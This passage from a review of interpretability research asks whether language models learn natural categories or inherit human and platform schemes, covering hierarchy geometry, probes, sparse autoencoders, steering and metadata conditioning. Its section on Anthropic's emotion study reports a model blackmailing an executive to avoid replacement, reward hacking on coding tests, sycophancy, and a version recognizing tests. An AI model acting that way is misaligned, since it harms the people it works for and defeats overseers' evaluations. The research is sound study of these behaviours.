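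Other critics accept that networks have become more alike but reject the Platonic explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) calls this explanation unmotivated and objects that Huh and colleagues don't explain what it would mean for a network to know the statistics of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the similarity may come from spurious correlations. It also describes a more modest reading, in which networks converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their data.

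The modest reading is easier to defend. People took the photographs and wrote the captions and web pages, so networks could be converging on what people find worth recording and how they usually describe it. But websites' category schemes help generate this data, so the modest reading doesn't rule out that models inherit concepts from those schemes.

### Hierarchies in a model's vocabulary

The weak version leaves open whether the world has natural divisions. The best evidence for it concerns hierarchies, such as owls being birds and birds being animals. Much of this evidence comes from the last step of a language model's calculation, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score that is higher the more likely the token is to come next. Each token has a list of numbers called an unembedding vector. The model multiplies each number by the matching entry in its final activations and adds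 the results to get the token's score.

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) derive the arrangement of these vectors from the effect of adding them to a model's activations. On their definition, a direction represents "animal" only if adding it makes animal words more probable without changing the relative probabilities of different kinds of animals, such as dogs and parrots. They prove that if such directions exist and their lengths are suitably chosen, the vector for "bird" must be the vector for "animal" plus another vector at a right angle to it.

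Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, using word classes from WordNet, the database that supplied ImageNet's labels. For each of 593 noun classes and 364 verb classes, they fitted a vector to 70% of the words and checked it on the rest. For most of the noun classes, the remaining words lined up with the vector as predicted. This pattern disappeared when they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words.

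They also calculated the effect of steering from "plant" toward "animal". On average, this raised the log-odds of an animal word over a plant word by 5.13, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log-odds of a reptile word over a mammal word changed by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.22, so the odds still changed by a factor of three or more for many individual pairs of words.

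Right angles alone are weak evidence that a model has a hierarchy. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online critique of an earlier version of the paper, repeated the analysis with categories made up of random objects and found much the same geometry. Replacing Gemma's trained vectors with random ones also gave similar results. The directions for joy and sadness were also at right angles, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

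Part of the explanation is that Park and colleagues first rescale the vectors, which pushes them toward right angles with each other. Suppose three words have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and we arbitrarily call all three "bleggs" and the first also a "lant". The vector for "blegg" is their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the step from "blegg" to "lant" is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Multiplying the matching entries of these two vectors and adding the results gives 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the vectors are at right angles and the categories pass the test even though they are meaningless.

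The 2025 version of Park and colleagues' paper partly answers this objection. In the example, the right angle appears because the words in "lant" are also in "blegg". Park and colleagues broke this overlap by choosing a separate random 70% of the words for each class. The right angles remained for Gemma's real vectors but not for the shuffled ones. Together with the test on held-out words, this is good evidence that Gemma's vocabulary reflects much of WordNet's hierarchy. The evidence doesn't show how the hierarchy got there, and they don't try to explain it.

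### How word statistics produce a hierarchy

Nava and Wyart offer an explanation based only on how often words appear together. In their account, the arrangement may be useful to a model, but that isn't why it arises. They start with a table with a row and a column for each word. Each entry is the PMI-like measure described earlier (the gap between the observed and chance frequencies, divided by their average), which lies between −2 and 2. They calculated the entries from English Wikipedia, keeping only nouns found in WordNet. They then counted pairs up to 16 places apart, giving closer pairs more weight.

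Their main assumption is that, apart from noise, an entry depends only on the distance between the two words in WordNet's hierarchy. Flower is one step from plant. It is two steps from tree, because the path goes up to plant and down again, and four steps from bird. They also assume that the entries are positive and get smaller with distance. To check this, they sampled 5,000 pairs at each distance from zero to six. The averages fell roughly exponentially, and the best fit for distance d was:

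f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

The next step is to find the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of weights, one for each word, and multiplying it by the table scales every weight by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. The patterns with the largest eigenvalues account for most of the differences between the lists of numbers that word2vec assigns to words. If the lists are short, word2vec keeps only these patterns.

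Nava and Wyart prove two theorems about an idealized hierarchy in which every word above the bottom level has exactly two children. The first is that each eigenvector can be chosen to have one of two forms. Either it gives the same weight to all words on the same level, or it contrasts the two branches below a single word, giving them opposite weights and giving zero to every other word.

The second theorem orders the patterns by eigenvalue. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue has only positive weights, so it doesn't separate any branches. Among the patterns that do, the main one for a higher split always has an eigenvalue at least as large as the main one for a lower split. This is because the table of numbers that determines a lower split is a corner of the table for a higher one, and adding rows and columns to a symmetric table can't reduce its largest eigenvalue. Broad divisions,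 such as plants and animals, therefore come before fine ones, such as birds and fish.

### A worked example with seven words

Nava and Wyart illustrate the theory with a small hierarchy. "Organism" is at the top, with "plant" and "animal" below it. "Flower" and "tree" are under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" are under "animal". For distances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the fitted formula gives entries of 1.967, 0.572, 0.166, 0.048 and 0.014.

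The split between flower and tree is the easiest to calculate. It gives flower a weight of 1, tree a weight of −1 and every other word a weight of zero. Flower's new weight is the sum of each entry in its row times the matching word's weight, which is f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80. Tree's new weight is −1.80. Every other word is equally far from flower and tree, so their contributions cancel and its weight stays at zero. The calculation therefore scales every weight by 1.80, which is the split's eigenvalue. The split between bird and fish has the same eigenvalue.

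For the split between plants and animals, let plant have weight p, and let flower and tree each have weight q. Animal, bird and fish have the corresponding negative weights, and organism has zero. If λ is the eigenvalue, the rows for plant and flower give:

λp = [f(0) − f(2)]p + 2[f(1) − f(3)]q = 1.80p + 1.05q

λq = [f(1) − f(3)]p + [f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4)]q = 0.52p + 2.11q

The largest solution has λ = 2.71, with q about 0.87 times p. The broad split has the largest λ because more words contribute to it. Flower and tree both support plant and each other.

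Real word counts are noisier than the theory assumes. Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 hierarchies of 15 words under each suitable starting word, such as "organism" or "cognition". The leading patterns in word2vec vectors and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors matched the theory much better than those in shuffled vectors did. Only 21 starting words had enough descendants for hierarchies of this size. For seven-word hierarchies, 144 did, and most of them still matched the theory better than a shuffled baseline.

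The match was much weaker for activations from the middle layers of Gemma and of a small Llama model. This is an important limit because probes and steering usually work on activations. But the test was simple. The models read each word on its own, and the researchers did not search for the best layer. There is other evidence of hierarchy inside models. According to Nava and Wyart, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) showed that a linear calculation can predict the activations for a general concept from those for a more specific one.

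Nava and Wyart also generated artificial word vectors from the fitted formula alone and repeated Park and colleagues' test on them. The step from a parent to its child was again nearly at a right angle to the parent, so the geometry doesn't require a special mechanism for handling hierarchies. This doesn't prove that Gemma acquired this geometry from word counts. Both accounts could be partly right, since Park and colleagues describe what the arrangement allows a model to do and Nava and Wyart describe how it could arise.

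### Adding a tag to the example

This mathematics doesn't require the groupings to come from the meanings of words. The following illustrative calculation is not in Nava and Wyart's paper. Suppose a photography site has a "Garden" tag, which people use for flowers and birds, and a "River" tag, which they use for trees and fish. The tags lead users to mention flowers and birds together more often, and likewise trees and fish. We can represent this by adding a constant, a, to the flower–bird and tree–fish entries and leaving the rest of the table unchanged.

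The tag's split gives flower and bird a weight of 1, tree and fish a weight of −1, and the other words a weight of 0. Flower's new weight is f(0) − f(2), as before, plus a from bird. (The two f(4) terms from bird and fish cancel.) The eigenvalue of the tag's split is therefore 1.80 + a. The tag also weakens the plant–animal split because it connects words on opposite sides, so 2.11 becomes 2.11 − a in the second equation above.

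| a | Flower near bird, relative to chance | Plant–animal eigenvalue | Tag eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 times | 2.71 | 1.80 |
| 0.3 | 1.37 times | 2.54 | 2.10 |
| 0.6 | 1.89 times | 2.41 | 2.40 |
| 0.9 | 2.68 times | 2.30 | 2.70 |

The two splits are equal when a is about 0.605. Beyond that point, a word2vec model that can represent only one split would separate garden words from river words instead of plants from animals, even if its training text contained neither tag.

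For this to happen, "flower" and "bird" would have to appear together about 1.9 times as often as chance predicts, slightly more than the 1.8 for "flower" and "plant". One photography site is unlikely to raise the rate that much for such common words across a whole training set. A site could more easily have this effect on a rarer word if it supplied much of the text that uses the word.

Weaker tags can also matter. Without the tags, the flower–tree and bird–fish splits have the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of the two is also an eigenvector. Even a small value of a breaks this tie, raising the eigenvalue of the mixture that groups flower with bird to 1.80 + a and lowering that of the mixture that groups flower with fish to 1.80 − a. Noise in real word counts also breaks ties, so a tag's effect would have to be larger than the noise to be noticeable.

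A model can therefore learn a platform's grouping from word statistics even after developers have removed every label. Supporters of the weak version are right that a model doesn't need labels to form concepts. But if those concepts depend on which words appear together, a menu that changes which words people write together will change the concepts too. In this respect, the weak version provides a mechanism for the inheritance view.

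It also allows a more precise comparison of forums with different menus. With the tags removed, researchers could count how often words occur together in each forum and predict which words a model trained on that forum would group together. If the models' groupings differed as predicted, and the differences matched those between the forums' menus, that would be evidence that models can inherit the menus' categories from word statistics alone.

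### WordNet is also a human scheme

Park and colleagues, like Nava and Wyart, judge a model's hierarchy by comparing it with WordNet, which people also built. WordNet's classes sometimes differ greatly from everyday ones. Under "animal", Park and colleagues found classes such as "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate" where most people would expect fish or insects. For their illustrations, they used ChatGPT-4 to list animal and plant words, and sorted the animals into six more familiar classes.

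Nava and Wyart had to simplify WordNet before using it. Some classes have more than one parent, so they kept whichever parent made the hierarchy deepest and settled ties alphabetically. They also removed words whose meaning was too ambiguous, which helped reduce 17,566 nouns to 11,735. These choices can't explain the whole match, because the shuffled vectors went through the same process and matched less well. But the result applies mainly to words with one clear meaning and one obvious parent, such as "owl" and "daisy", and less to words like "fairness", which could belong under economics, manners or law.

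Some of the closeness between words and their WordNet parents may also come from the choice of Wikipedia, where the convention is to begin an article by stating what kind of thing its subject is. An article about owls, for example, will mention birds almost immediately.

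## The view that researchers supply the categories they find

Researchers usually test whether a model has a concept of fairness by collecting texts, labeling some of them "fair" and looking for a direction in the model's activations that separates those texts from the rest. This method returns a direction for whatever labels it is given, so a model can seem to have a human category mainly because researchers tested for that category and no other.

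Suppose a researcher takes the six reactions on a social network's menu, collects texts that express each one, and averages the model's activations for each reaction. This produces six directions, but it doesn't show that the model learned its categories from the menu, because starting with a psychology textbook's list of twenty emotions would have produced twenty directions from the same model.

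### What a successful probe shows

A probe can separate texts by almost any labels if there are few enough texts. For example, if each text's activations are a list of 4,000 numbers, a probe can usually divide 200 texts perfectly into two groups that a researcher assigned by coin toss. It would be right only about half the time on new texts, so researchers test probes on texts they held back. An arbitrary category can still pass this test. A probe for texts that "mention soup or a weekday" could do well on new texts if the model represents both soup and weekdays, even if the model doesn't represent them as a single category.

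Probes can also pick up information that the model ignores. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Guide Labs, reviews several such results. In some studies, probes recovered linguistic information with high accuracy even from randomized word representations. In others, they extracted properties in the model's representations of words that did not affect its output.

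Researchers may also use human categories out of habit. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" wherever an abstract refers to a system or model. By this measure, the share of abstracts about large language models with at least one human-like description rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. In an older collection of language-processing papers, the rates were highest for interpretability, ethics and dialogue. Ibrahim and Cheng accept that thinking of models as human-like has often been productive, but argue that it narrows the questions researchers ask. Their measure suggests that the habit is strong in interpretability, where researchers look for concepts inside models, though it can't show that any particular finding is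 wrong.

### Anthropic's emotion study

The study of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a good test of this view because the researchers chose the list of words but also measured what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write stories for each of 171 emotion words and used the activations to find a direction for each word.

The researchers took several steps to keep the directions from picking up something trivial. They told the model to convey a character's emotion without using the word for it or any direct synonym, so fear, for example, had to come through in actions, bodily sensations or dialogue. They averaged the activations only from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They also removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral dialogues, but their main findings held without this step.

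The directions for "blissful", "hostile" and other emotions predicted the model's choices between activities, and steering with them changed those choices. Across the 35 emotions tested by steering, those that correlated more strongly with preference tended to have larger steering effects in the same direction (a correlation of 0.85).

They also tested misaligned behavior. In one scenario, the model acts as an assistant that reads a company's emails and learns that a new system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The measure is how often it resorts to blackmail. (They used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final one recognized the scenario as a test too often.) In another test, the model has to write a function that sums lists of numbers faster than is really possible. It can admit failure or write code that passes the tests by a trick, which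 researchers call reward hacking. Steering at 5% of the activations' typical size had large effects on both:

| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking on the summing task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven such coding tasks, reward hacking rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering toward it. Steering toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic (it agreed with users when it shouldn't), while steering away from them made it harsher.

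These effects would be hard to explain if the directions had nothing to do with how the model works, but they don't show that desperation is the category the model uses. The "desperate" direction also makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, so the model might have a broader category of pressure or threat, and desperation may be only the part of it that English speakers have a word for.

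Researchers also chose the categories of behavior. When they steered the model strongly away from "calm", it often emailed the whole company about the affair instead of threatening the executive. They didn't count this as blackmail, although it was arguably worse.

### What the word list settles

The list determines how many emotions the study can find and how finely it divides them. It has separate entries for "afraid", "scared", "frightened" and "terrified", and it includes "kind", "lazy" and "stuck", which many people wouldn't call emotions. If the model groups situations in a way that no English word describes, the study has no direction for that group.

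The list also affects the directions themselves, because each is relative to the average for the whole list. Suppose the average activations are (4, 2) for happy stories and (0, 2) for sad ones. The overall average is (2, 2), so the direction for "happy" is (2, 0). If the researcher adds "angry", with average activations of (2, 8), the overall average becomes (2, 4) and the direction for "happy" becomes (2, −2). The direction for "happy" now partly means "not angry", even though the model hasn't changed.

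The list doesn't determine how the directions relate to each other. The main pattern of variation among them ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and accounted for 26% of the variance. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of human ratings, it had a correlation of 0.81 with rated pleasantness. The next pattern accounted for 15% of the variance and roughly followed how intense people find each emotion, with a correlation of 0.66. Nobody had built these dimensions into the model or the procedure. Sofroniew and colleagues aren't surprised by this, however, and expect that a simple analysis of the emotion words alone might give a similar arrangement.

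It also doesn't determine which texts activate a direction. The "terrified" direction is more active when a user mentions taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and feeling great than when the dose is 1,000 milligrams. The two messages differ by one digit, so the direction seems to respond to the danger rather than to frightening words.

The results can also contradict the categories researchers bring. The team built separate directions for the human's emotions and the assistant's, using dialogues in which the two felt differently. The directions for whoever was speaking closely resembled each other, whether the speaker was the human or the assistant, and so did the directions for whoever was listening. The same split between speaker and listener appeared when the characters were two people with names. If the team's labels had determined the result, the model would have seemed to have one set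 of emotion representations for humans and another for assistants.

One of the team's own probes shows how misleading labels can be. To test whether the model keeps track of a character's underlying emotion even when it isn't relevant to the text, they trained a probe to distinguish 15 emotions in dialogues where characters expressed, hid or didn't mention what they felt. The probe's accuracy was between 39% and 83%, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But in a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and the team concluded that the probe might have learned quirks of its training dialogues. Based on the accuracy scores alone, they could have reported a category that probably exists only in their data.

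### Do sparse autoencoders avoid the problem?

Researchers still affect which features a sparse autoencoder finds, even though nobody labels the texts in advance. They choose how many features to allow, how many can be active at once and which text to use.

The number of features in a sparse autoencoder affects how finely it divides concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from large autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the smaller autoencoders' reconstructions, so the smaller autoencoders had been missing information. They also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and found that features from a large autoencoder often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. For example, a feature for restaurant bills might break down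 into one for restaurants and one for money. An autoencoder's features are therefore neither a complete list of what the model represents nor the smallest units of that representation.

In a larger autoencoder, a broad feature can also fail to activate on some of the examples it should cover. Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is known. Suppose an autoencoder has a feature for words that begin with L and another for the word "lion". Because training rewards using few features, the "lion" feature can carry the information about the letter too. The L feature then doesn't activate on "lion", despite activating on most other L words. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. They found it in Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders that Google released for its Gemma 2 models, and it was more common in larger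 autoencoders and in those that allowed fewer active features.

They also measured splitting, in which several features each cover part of one broad property. They trained a probe to recognize a word's first letter using only the most useful feature, then allowed it two. The second feature made little difference for N, but accuracy jumped for L, which suggests that the autoencoder had divided L words between two features.

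Absorption could easily mislead someone looking for inherited categories. A feature for "Economics" posts might fail to activate on posts about splitting a restaurant bill because a separate feature for restaurant bills has absorbed it. A researcher could mistake this gap for evidence that the model had learned a moderator's decision to file those posts elsewhere. The earlier suggestion of counting features to see how finely a model divides a subject has the same weakness. Even if both autoencoders are the same size, the larger count may come from how the autoencoder split the features.

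The features an autoencoder learns also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random starting numbers. In autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a universal list of what the model "truly" uses. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. According to Madsen and colleagues, that paper found that partly random autoencoders matched fully trained ones on some standard tests of probing and of editing a model's behavior.

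*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this criticism. It estimates how likely each feature is to reappear in a retrained autoencoder. The features that reappeared carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. The others had little effect individually, and most responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

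Even the unstable features weren't simply noise. Suppose a model uses a plane of directions for some property. One autoencoder might learn the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). They share no feature, but both pairs span the same plane. Researchers can therefore have more confidence in features and planes that recur across runs. Recurrence doesn't remove the influence of the text, though. An autoencoder trained on activations from court rulings is unlikely to learn a feature for jokes, however often someone retrains it.

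### Who names the features?

An autoencoder can have many thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model name them. This last step can therefore introduce human categories, even though the autoencoder is trained without labels.

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) show that a single name can leave out much of what a feature responds to. For each feature, they collect 1,000 excerpts that strongly activate it, sort them into five groups by meaning, and have Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro name each group. They applied this method to a neuron (a single number among the activations) in the older model GPT-2 XL. Earlier work had said the neuron might have only one meaning, but the new method assigned it several, including quantities, personal experiences, and the words "a" and "an".

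To check the names, they generated texts to match each one and measured how often these texts activated the neuron more strongly than unrelated texts did. Guessing would score 0.5. The best of a neuron's five names scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.65 for names borrowed from other neurons. The average name scored 0.65, compared with 0.52 for borrowed ones. The names carry information, but a typical name is a weak guide to when its neuron will be active. Smaller language models produced vague or generic names in early trials, so the apparent category depends partly on which model names the neuron.

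### Different steering vectors can have the same effect

Steering tests whether a direction changes what the model writes, which a label or name can't do. But a direction that changes the output isn't necessarily the one the model uses to represent the concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

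For small amounts of steering, the change in the scores of possible next tokens is roughly:

change in scores ≈ α × J × v

Here v is the steering vector, α is its strength, and J is a table showing how much each token's score changes when each activation increases slightly. Some vectors v₀ have no effect on the scores, so J × v₀ = 0. Adding v₀ to v doesn't change v's effect on the scores, because J × (v + v₀) = J × v.

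Suppose that each activation list has three numbers and that the later layers respond only to the sum of the first two. Steering with (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) or (−1, 3, 0) raises that sum by 2. The first two vectors are at right angles, and the third points partly away from the first, with a cosine of −0.32. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.) If all three make the model more polite, we can't tell from its output which of them, if any, is the politeness direction.

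Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this with small Llama and Qwen models on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they found a steering vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, then added a random vector at a right angle to it. They compared the results using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors for each trait, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. They also took a second vector for each trait from the direction in which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were about 123 degrees apart (a cosine of −0.54), but their effects differed by a d of only 0.19.

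Both the proof and the tests have limits. The proof relies on an approximation that gets worse as steering gets stronger. The table J also differs from prompt to prompt, so adding a vector that has no effect on one prompt could have an effect on another. In the tests, two vectors will look equivalent if neither has much effect, so the comparisons are most informative where steering clearly changed the trait.

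The result is a bigger problem for claims about where a model represents a concept than for claims that the concept matters to the model's behavior. If several vectors all make a model more polite, the model may still treat politeness as a kind. But a researcher who finds that two models have different directions for "fair" can't conclude that they have different concepts, because the vectors may differ only in a part that doesn't affect the output.

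### The defenders' reply

Defenders of preset concepts accept that researchers choose the questions, but argue that the directions pass tests arbitrary labels would fail. In *From Stories to Features* (2026), Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues extended Anthropic's method to 1,036 pairs of opposites related to AI safety. For each pair, two language models worked from a one-sentence description to write a total of 2,000 stories in five languages and ten genres. The direction is the average for one side's stories minus the average for the other's, calculated separately in each of six models.

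The directions worked on stories unlike those that produced them. When the researchers left one language out of the stories used to find the directions, the directions still separated the two sides of a pair in that language almost perfectly. The researchers then searched 128,000 real chatbot conversations and 128,000 passages of web text. Another language model confirmed at least one clear example among the highest-ranked texts for every pair, and at least 16 for more than 1,020 of the pairs. Steering also worked for almost all of the pairs, although the average score for expressing the concept while staying relevant and fluent was only about 1.2 out of 2 at the best settings.

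The researchers also partly answer Venkatesh and Kurapath. With 8 stories for each side, two directions for the same pair both separated new stories well but had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47 with each other. When the researchers split the full set of 1,000 stories for each side into two halves and took a direction from each half, the cosine was above 0.99. One method therefore gives a stable direction with enough data, although a different method might still give a different one.

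These results rule out the idea that the directions merely reflect quirks of particular stories. They are weaker evidence that the model divides the world into these 1,036 pairs. The method found real examples for every concept on the list, and a method that accepts every concept can't distinguish the model's categories from the researcher's. A useful control would add arbitrary categories, such as "stories about a proud baker or a lonely sailor", and test whether their directions transfer and steer equally well. If they did, success on these tests would show that the model can represent a category, but not that it treats the category as one kind of thing.

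Scherbakov and colleagues also point out that a concept's name alone doesn't determine a direction, because the direction also depends on the chosen opposite. Telling someone a hard truth might count as kindness when the opposite is cruelty, but not when it is bluntness. A researcher who uses only one of these pairs could easily conclude that the model has the wrong concept of kindness, when the difference came from the choice of opposite.

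Other evidence depends less on a list of emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues, who found emotion features with sparse autoencoders instead of labeled stories. These features were also arranged by pleasantness and intensity, and they predicted how people rate emotional words in several languages. Someone still had to decide which features counted as emotions, but the agreement between such different methods makes it less likely that Anthropic's word list created the arrangement.

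### Building the categories in before training

Guide Labs trains a model to use the researchers' categories, which avoids the question of whether the model has them. Madsen and colleagues fixed a list of 33,732 concepts before training Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that fills in missing words in blocks rather than strictly one at a time.

Language models produced most of the list. A model from the French company Mistral read 44 million short passages and wrote about 500 million tags for them, describing topic, purpose and tone, among other things. The researchers grouped the 14 million distinct tags by similarity into 80,000 clusters. The model scored how coherent each cluster was, and the researchers discarded about 17,000 that scored poorly. The model then named the rest, and the researchers merged near-duplicates. The researchers themselves chose the short lists for tone,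 demographic references and alignment. A smaller model, trained on the results, labeled the whole training set, about 1.5 trillion tokens.

Steerling's activations pass through a layer that divides them into three parts:

activations = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Training rewards the model for activating the named concepts that match a passage's labels. There are many more unnamed concepts, which come to capture what the named ones leave out. Each possible word's score is the sum of the three parts' contributions, so researchers can calculate exactly how much a named concept added to a prediction. They can also steer the model with a direction it is known to use, which avoids some of the uncertainty about steering vectors.

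The names seem reasonable to people. Annotators saw only the words most associated with a concept and rated from 1 to 5 how well various names fit them. The list's own names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 or less for names of similar but different concepts. But this comparison covered only 34 concepts. In an earlier round with 100 concepts, annotators found the words clearly recognizable as one concept in only 55% of responses.

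A concept's name can be accurate but incomplete. Madsen and colleagues describe a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. Their calculation would correctly measure how much the concept affected a prediction, but a reader would attribute the effect to sports.

It is also unclear how much the named concepts contribute to Steerling's word scores. Named and unnamed concepts together made up about 88% of the total size of the contributions to those scores. If the named concepts added 2.0 to a word's score, the unnamed ones 0.5 and the remainder 0.3, their combined share would be 2.5 / 2.8, or 89%. The share would be the same if the named concepts added 0.5 and the unnamed ones 2.0.

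Steerling shows that a model can work well with categories that others chose for it. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. But it also needed many unnamed concepts, so the preset list was not enough by itself. Websites may also have influenced the list. The Mistral model learned from human text, so if it absorbed the habits of people who tag posts, its tags could carry platform categories into Steerling as if they were neutral concepts.

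## Do tags and source labels change what a model represents?

The clearest way to test whether a model has inherited human categories is to change only the labels on its training text. But most language models are trained on few such labels, because developers remove much of each web page before training.

### What page cleaning removes

A web page is written in HTML, code that mixes the text with menus, buttons and layout. A program called an extractor picks out the text, and its rules determine whether tags are kept. For example, the extractor jusText divides a page into blocks and keeps or discards each one based on its length, its share of links and how many common words (such as "the") it contains. A row of clickable tags is short, consists entirely of links and has almost no common words, so jusText will probably discard it. Another extractor, trafilatura, is designed to keep more kinds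 of content, including lists and comments.

In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran all three extractors on the same web crawl and filtered each version the same way. Of the pages that survived filtering in at least one version, 61% survived in only one. Combining the versions gave up to 71% more tokens than using resiliparse alone. Models trained on the different versions did about equally well on standard language benchmarks, which may be why developers had paid little attention to the choice of extractor.

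The average scores hid large differences. jusText generally deletes tables, while resiliparse and trafilatura keep them in some form. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on data in which a fifth of the text came from pages with tables, then asked them questions about tables. The model trained on resiliparse's text scored 11.9%, compared with 3.7% for trafilatura and 1.6% for jusText. This shows that an extractor can remove most of what a model needs for one ability without much effect on its general scores. Li and colleagues didn't test tags or reaction buttons, but the same could be true of a concept that depends on tags.

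Older cleaning rules were cruder. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) describes how the developers of C4, a widely used web dataset, kept only lines that ended in punctuation such as a period. This rule deletes most headings, and would also delete the tag "Economics" or a button labeled "Helpful" if either stood on its own line. Llama 3's developers removed the symbols that mark headings and lists because they found the symbols made the model worse.

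In tests on five language models, Freeburg found that deleting a heading made the text after it harder to predict, but writing the same heading in a different notation had no measurable effect. If tags work the same way, a model would lose some information if the word "Economics" were deleted, but little if only its tag formatting were removed.

Developers have reasons to clean pages even more thoroughly. *Dripper* (2025) uses a small language model to extract a page's main content, and a model trained on the resulting text outperformed one trained on text extracted by trafilatura. But a page's address usually remains available after cleaning, because datasets store it separately from the text. Li and colleagues used addresses to train a classifier to select tables, treating those from Wikipedia and government sites as good examples and those from forums and user profiles as bad ones. A source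 can therefore affect which text a model is trained on, even if that text doesn't include the source's name.

### Putting the labels back

CTRL, a 2019 language model, was an early attempt to train on labels deliberately. Its developers began each document with a code, such as its subreddit or web address, and users could then request similar text by starting their prompt with the same code. Researchers now call this approach metadata conditioning.

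Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a simple formula for what a label does. Suppose the training text comes from Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label, the model has to work out the source from the text so far, and its prediction is a weighted average:

P(word | text) = P(word | text, Wikipedia) × P(Wikipedia | text) + P(word | text, Reddit) × P(Reddit | text)

Suppose the next word after "Splitting the bill equally is" is "unfair" 30% of the time on Reddit and 5% of the time on Wikipedia. If the text so far suggests a 20% chance that the source is Reddit and an 80% chance that it is Wikipedia, the model should give "unfair" a probability of 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10. A few sentences of slang might raise the chance of Reddit to 80% and the probability of "unfair" to 0.25. If a label identifies the source as Reddit, the probability is 0.30.

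A source label could help a model learn the style of each source, because the model no longer has to infer which source the text came from. For the same reason, the model gets less training in recognizing a source from the text alone. Experiments have found both effects.

### Web addresses

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. The model learned to predict only the text. They left the domains out for the last 10% so that the model would learn to work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without domains. The model without domains needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so adding domains reduced the data needed by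 a third. They ran each experiment only once, but found gains at four model sizes and on three datasets.

When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the model averaged 56.7%, the same as with real addresses. It averaged 56.6% with short topics written by a language model, such as "technology leader biography", but 56.2% when they cut each address down to its ending, such as "org". The model seems to benefit from learning which pages belong together, provided the groups aren't too broad.

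This supports part of the inheritance view, because it shows that grouping text can affect training even if the groups have no meaningful names. But a benchmark score doesn't show whether the model treats a group as one kind of thing.

Adding a web address to a question gives better evidence. On a set of commonsense questions, the model trained with addresses scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% when the question began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with that of the trivia site Fact Monster. The model had learned to associate different sources with different content, which is one sign of a concept. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also helped, so the model must have used the words in the address as well as what it had learned about particular sites.

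Some developers now use such labels in large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes putting each document's type, language, domain and source before its text during pretraining. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of news text and location, recommends keeping geographic labels. It suggests that the web address carries most of the useful information because it can reveal a page's country and publisher.

### Why did quality scores work in one study and not in another?

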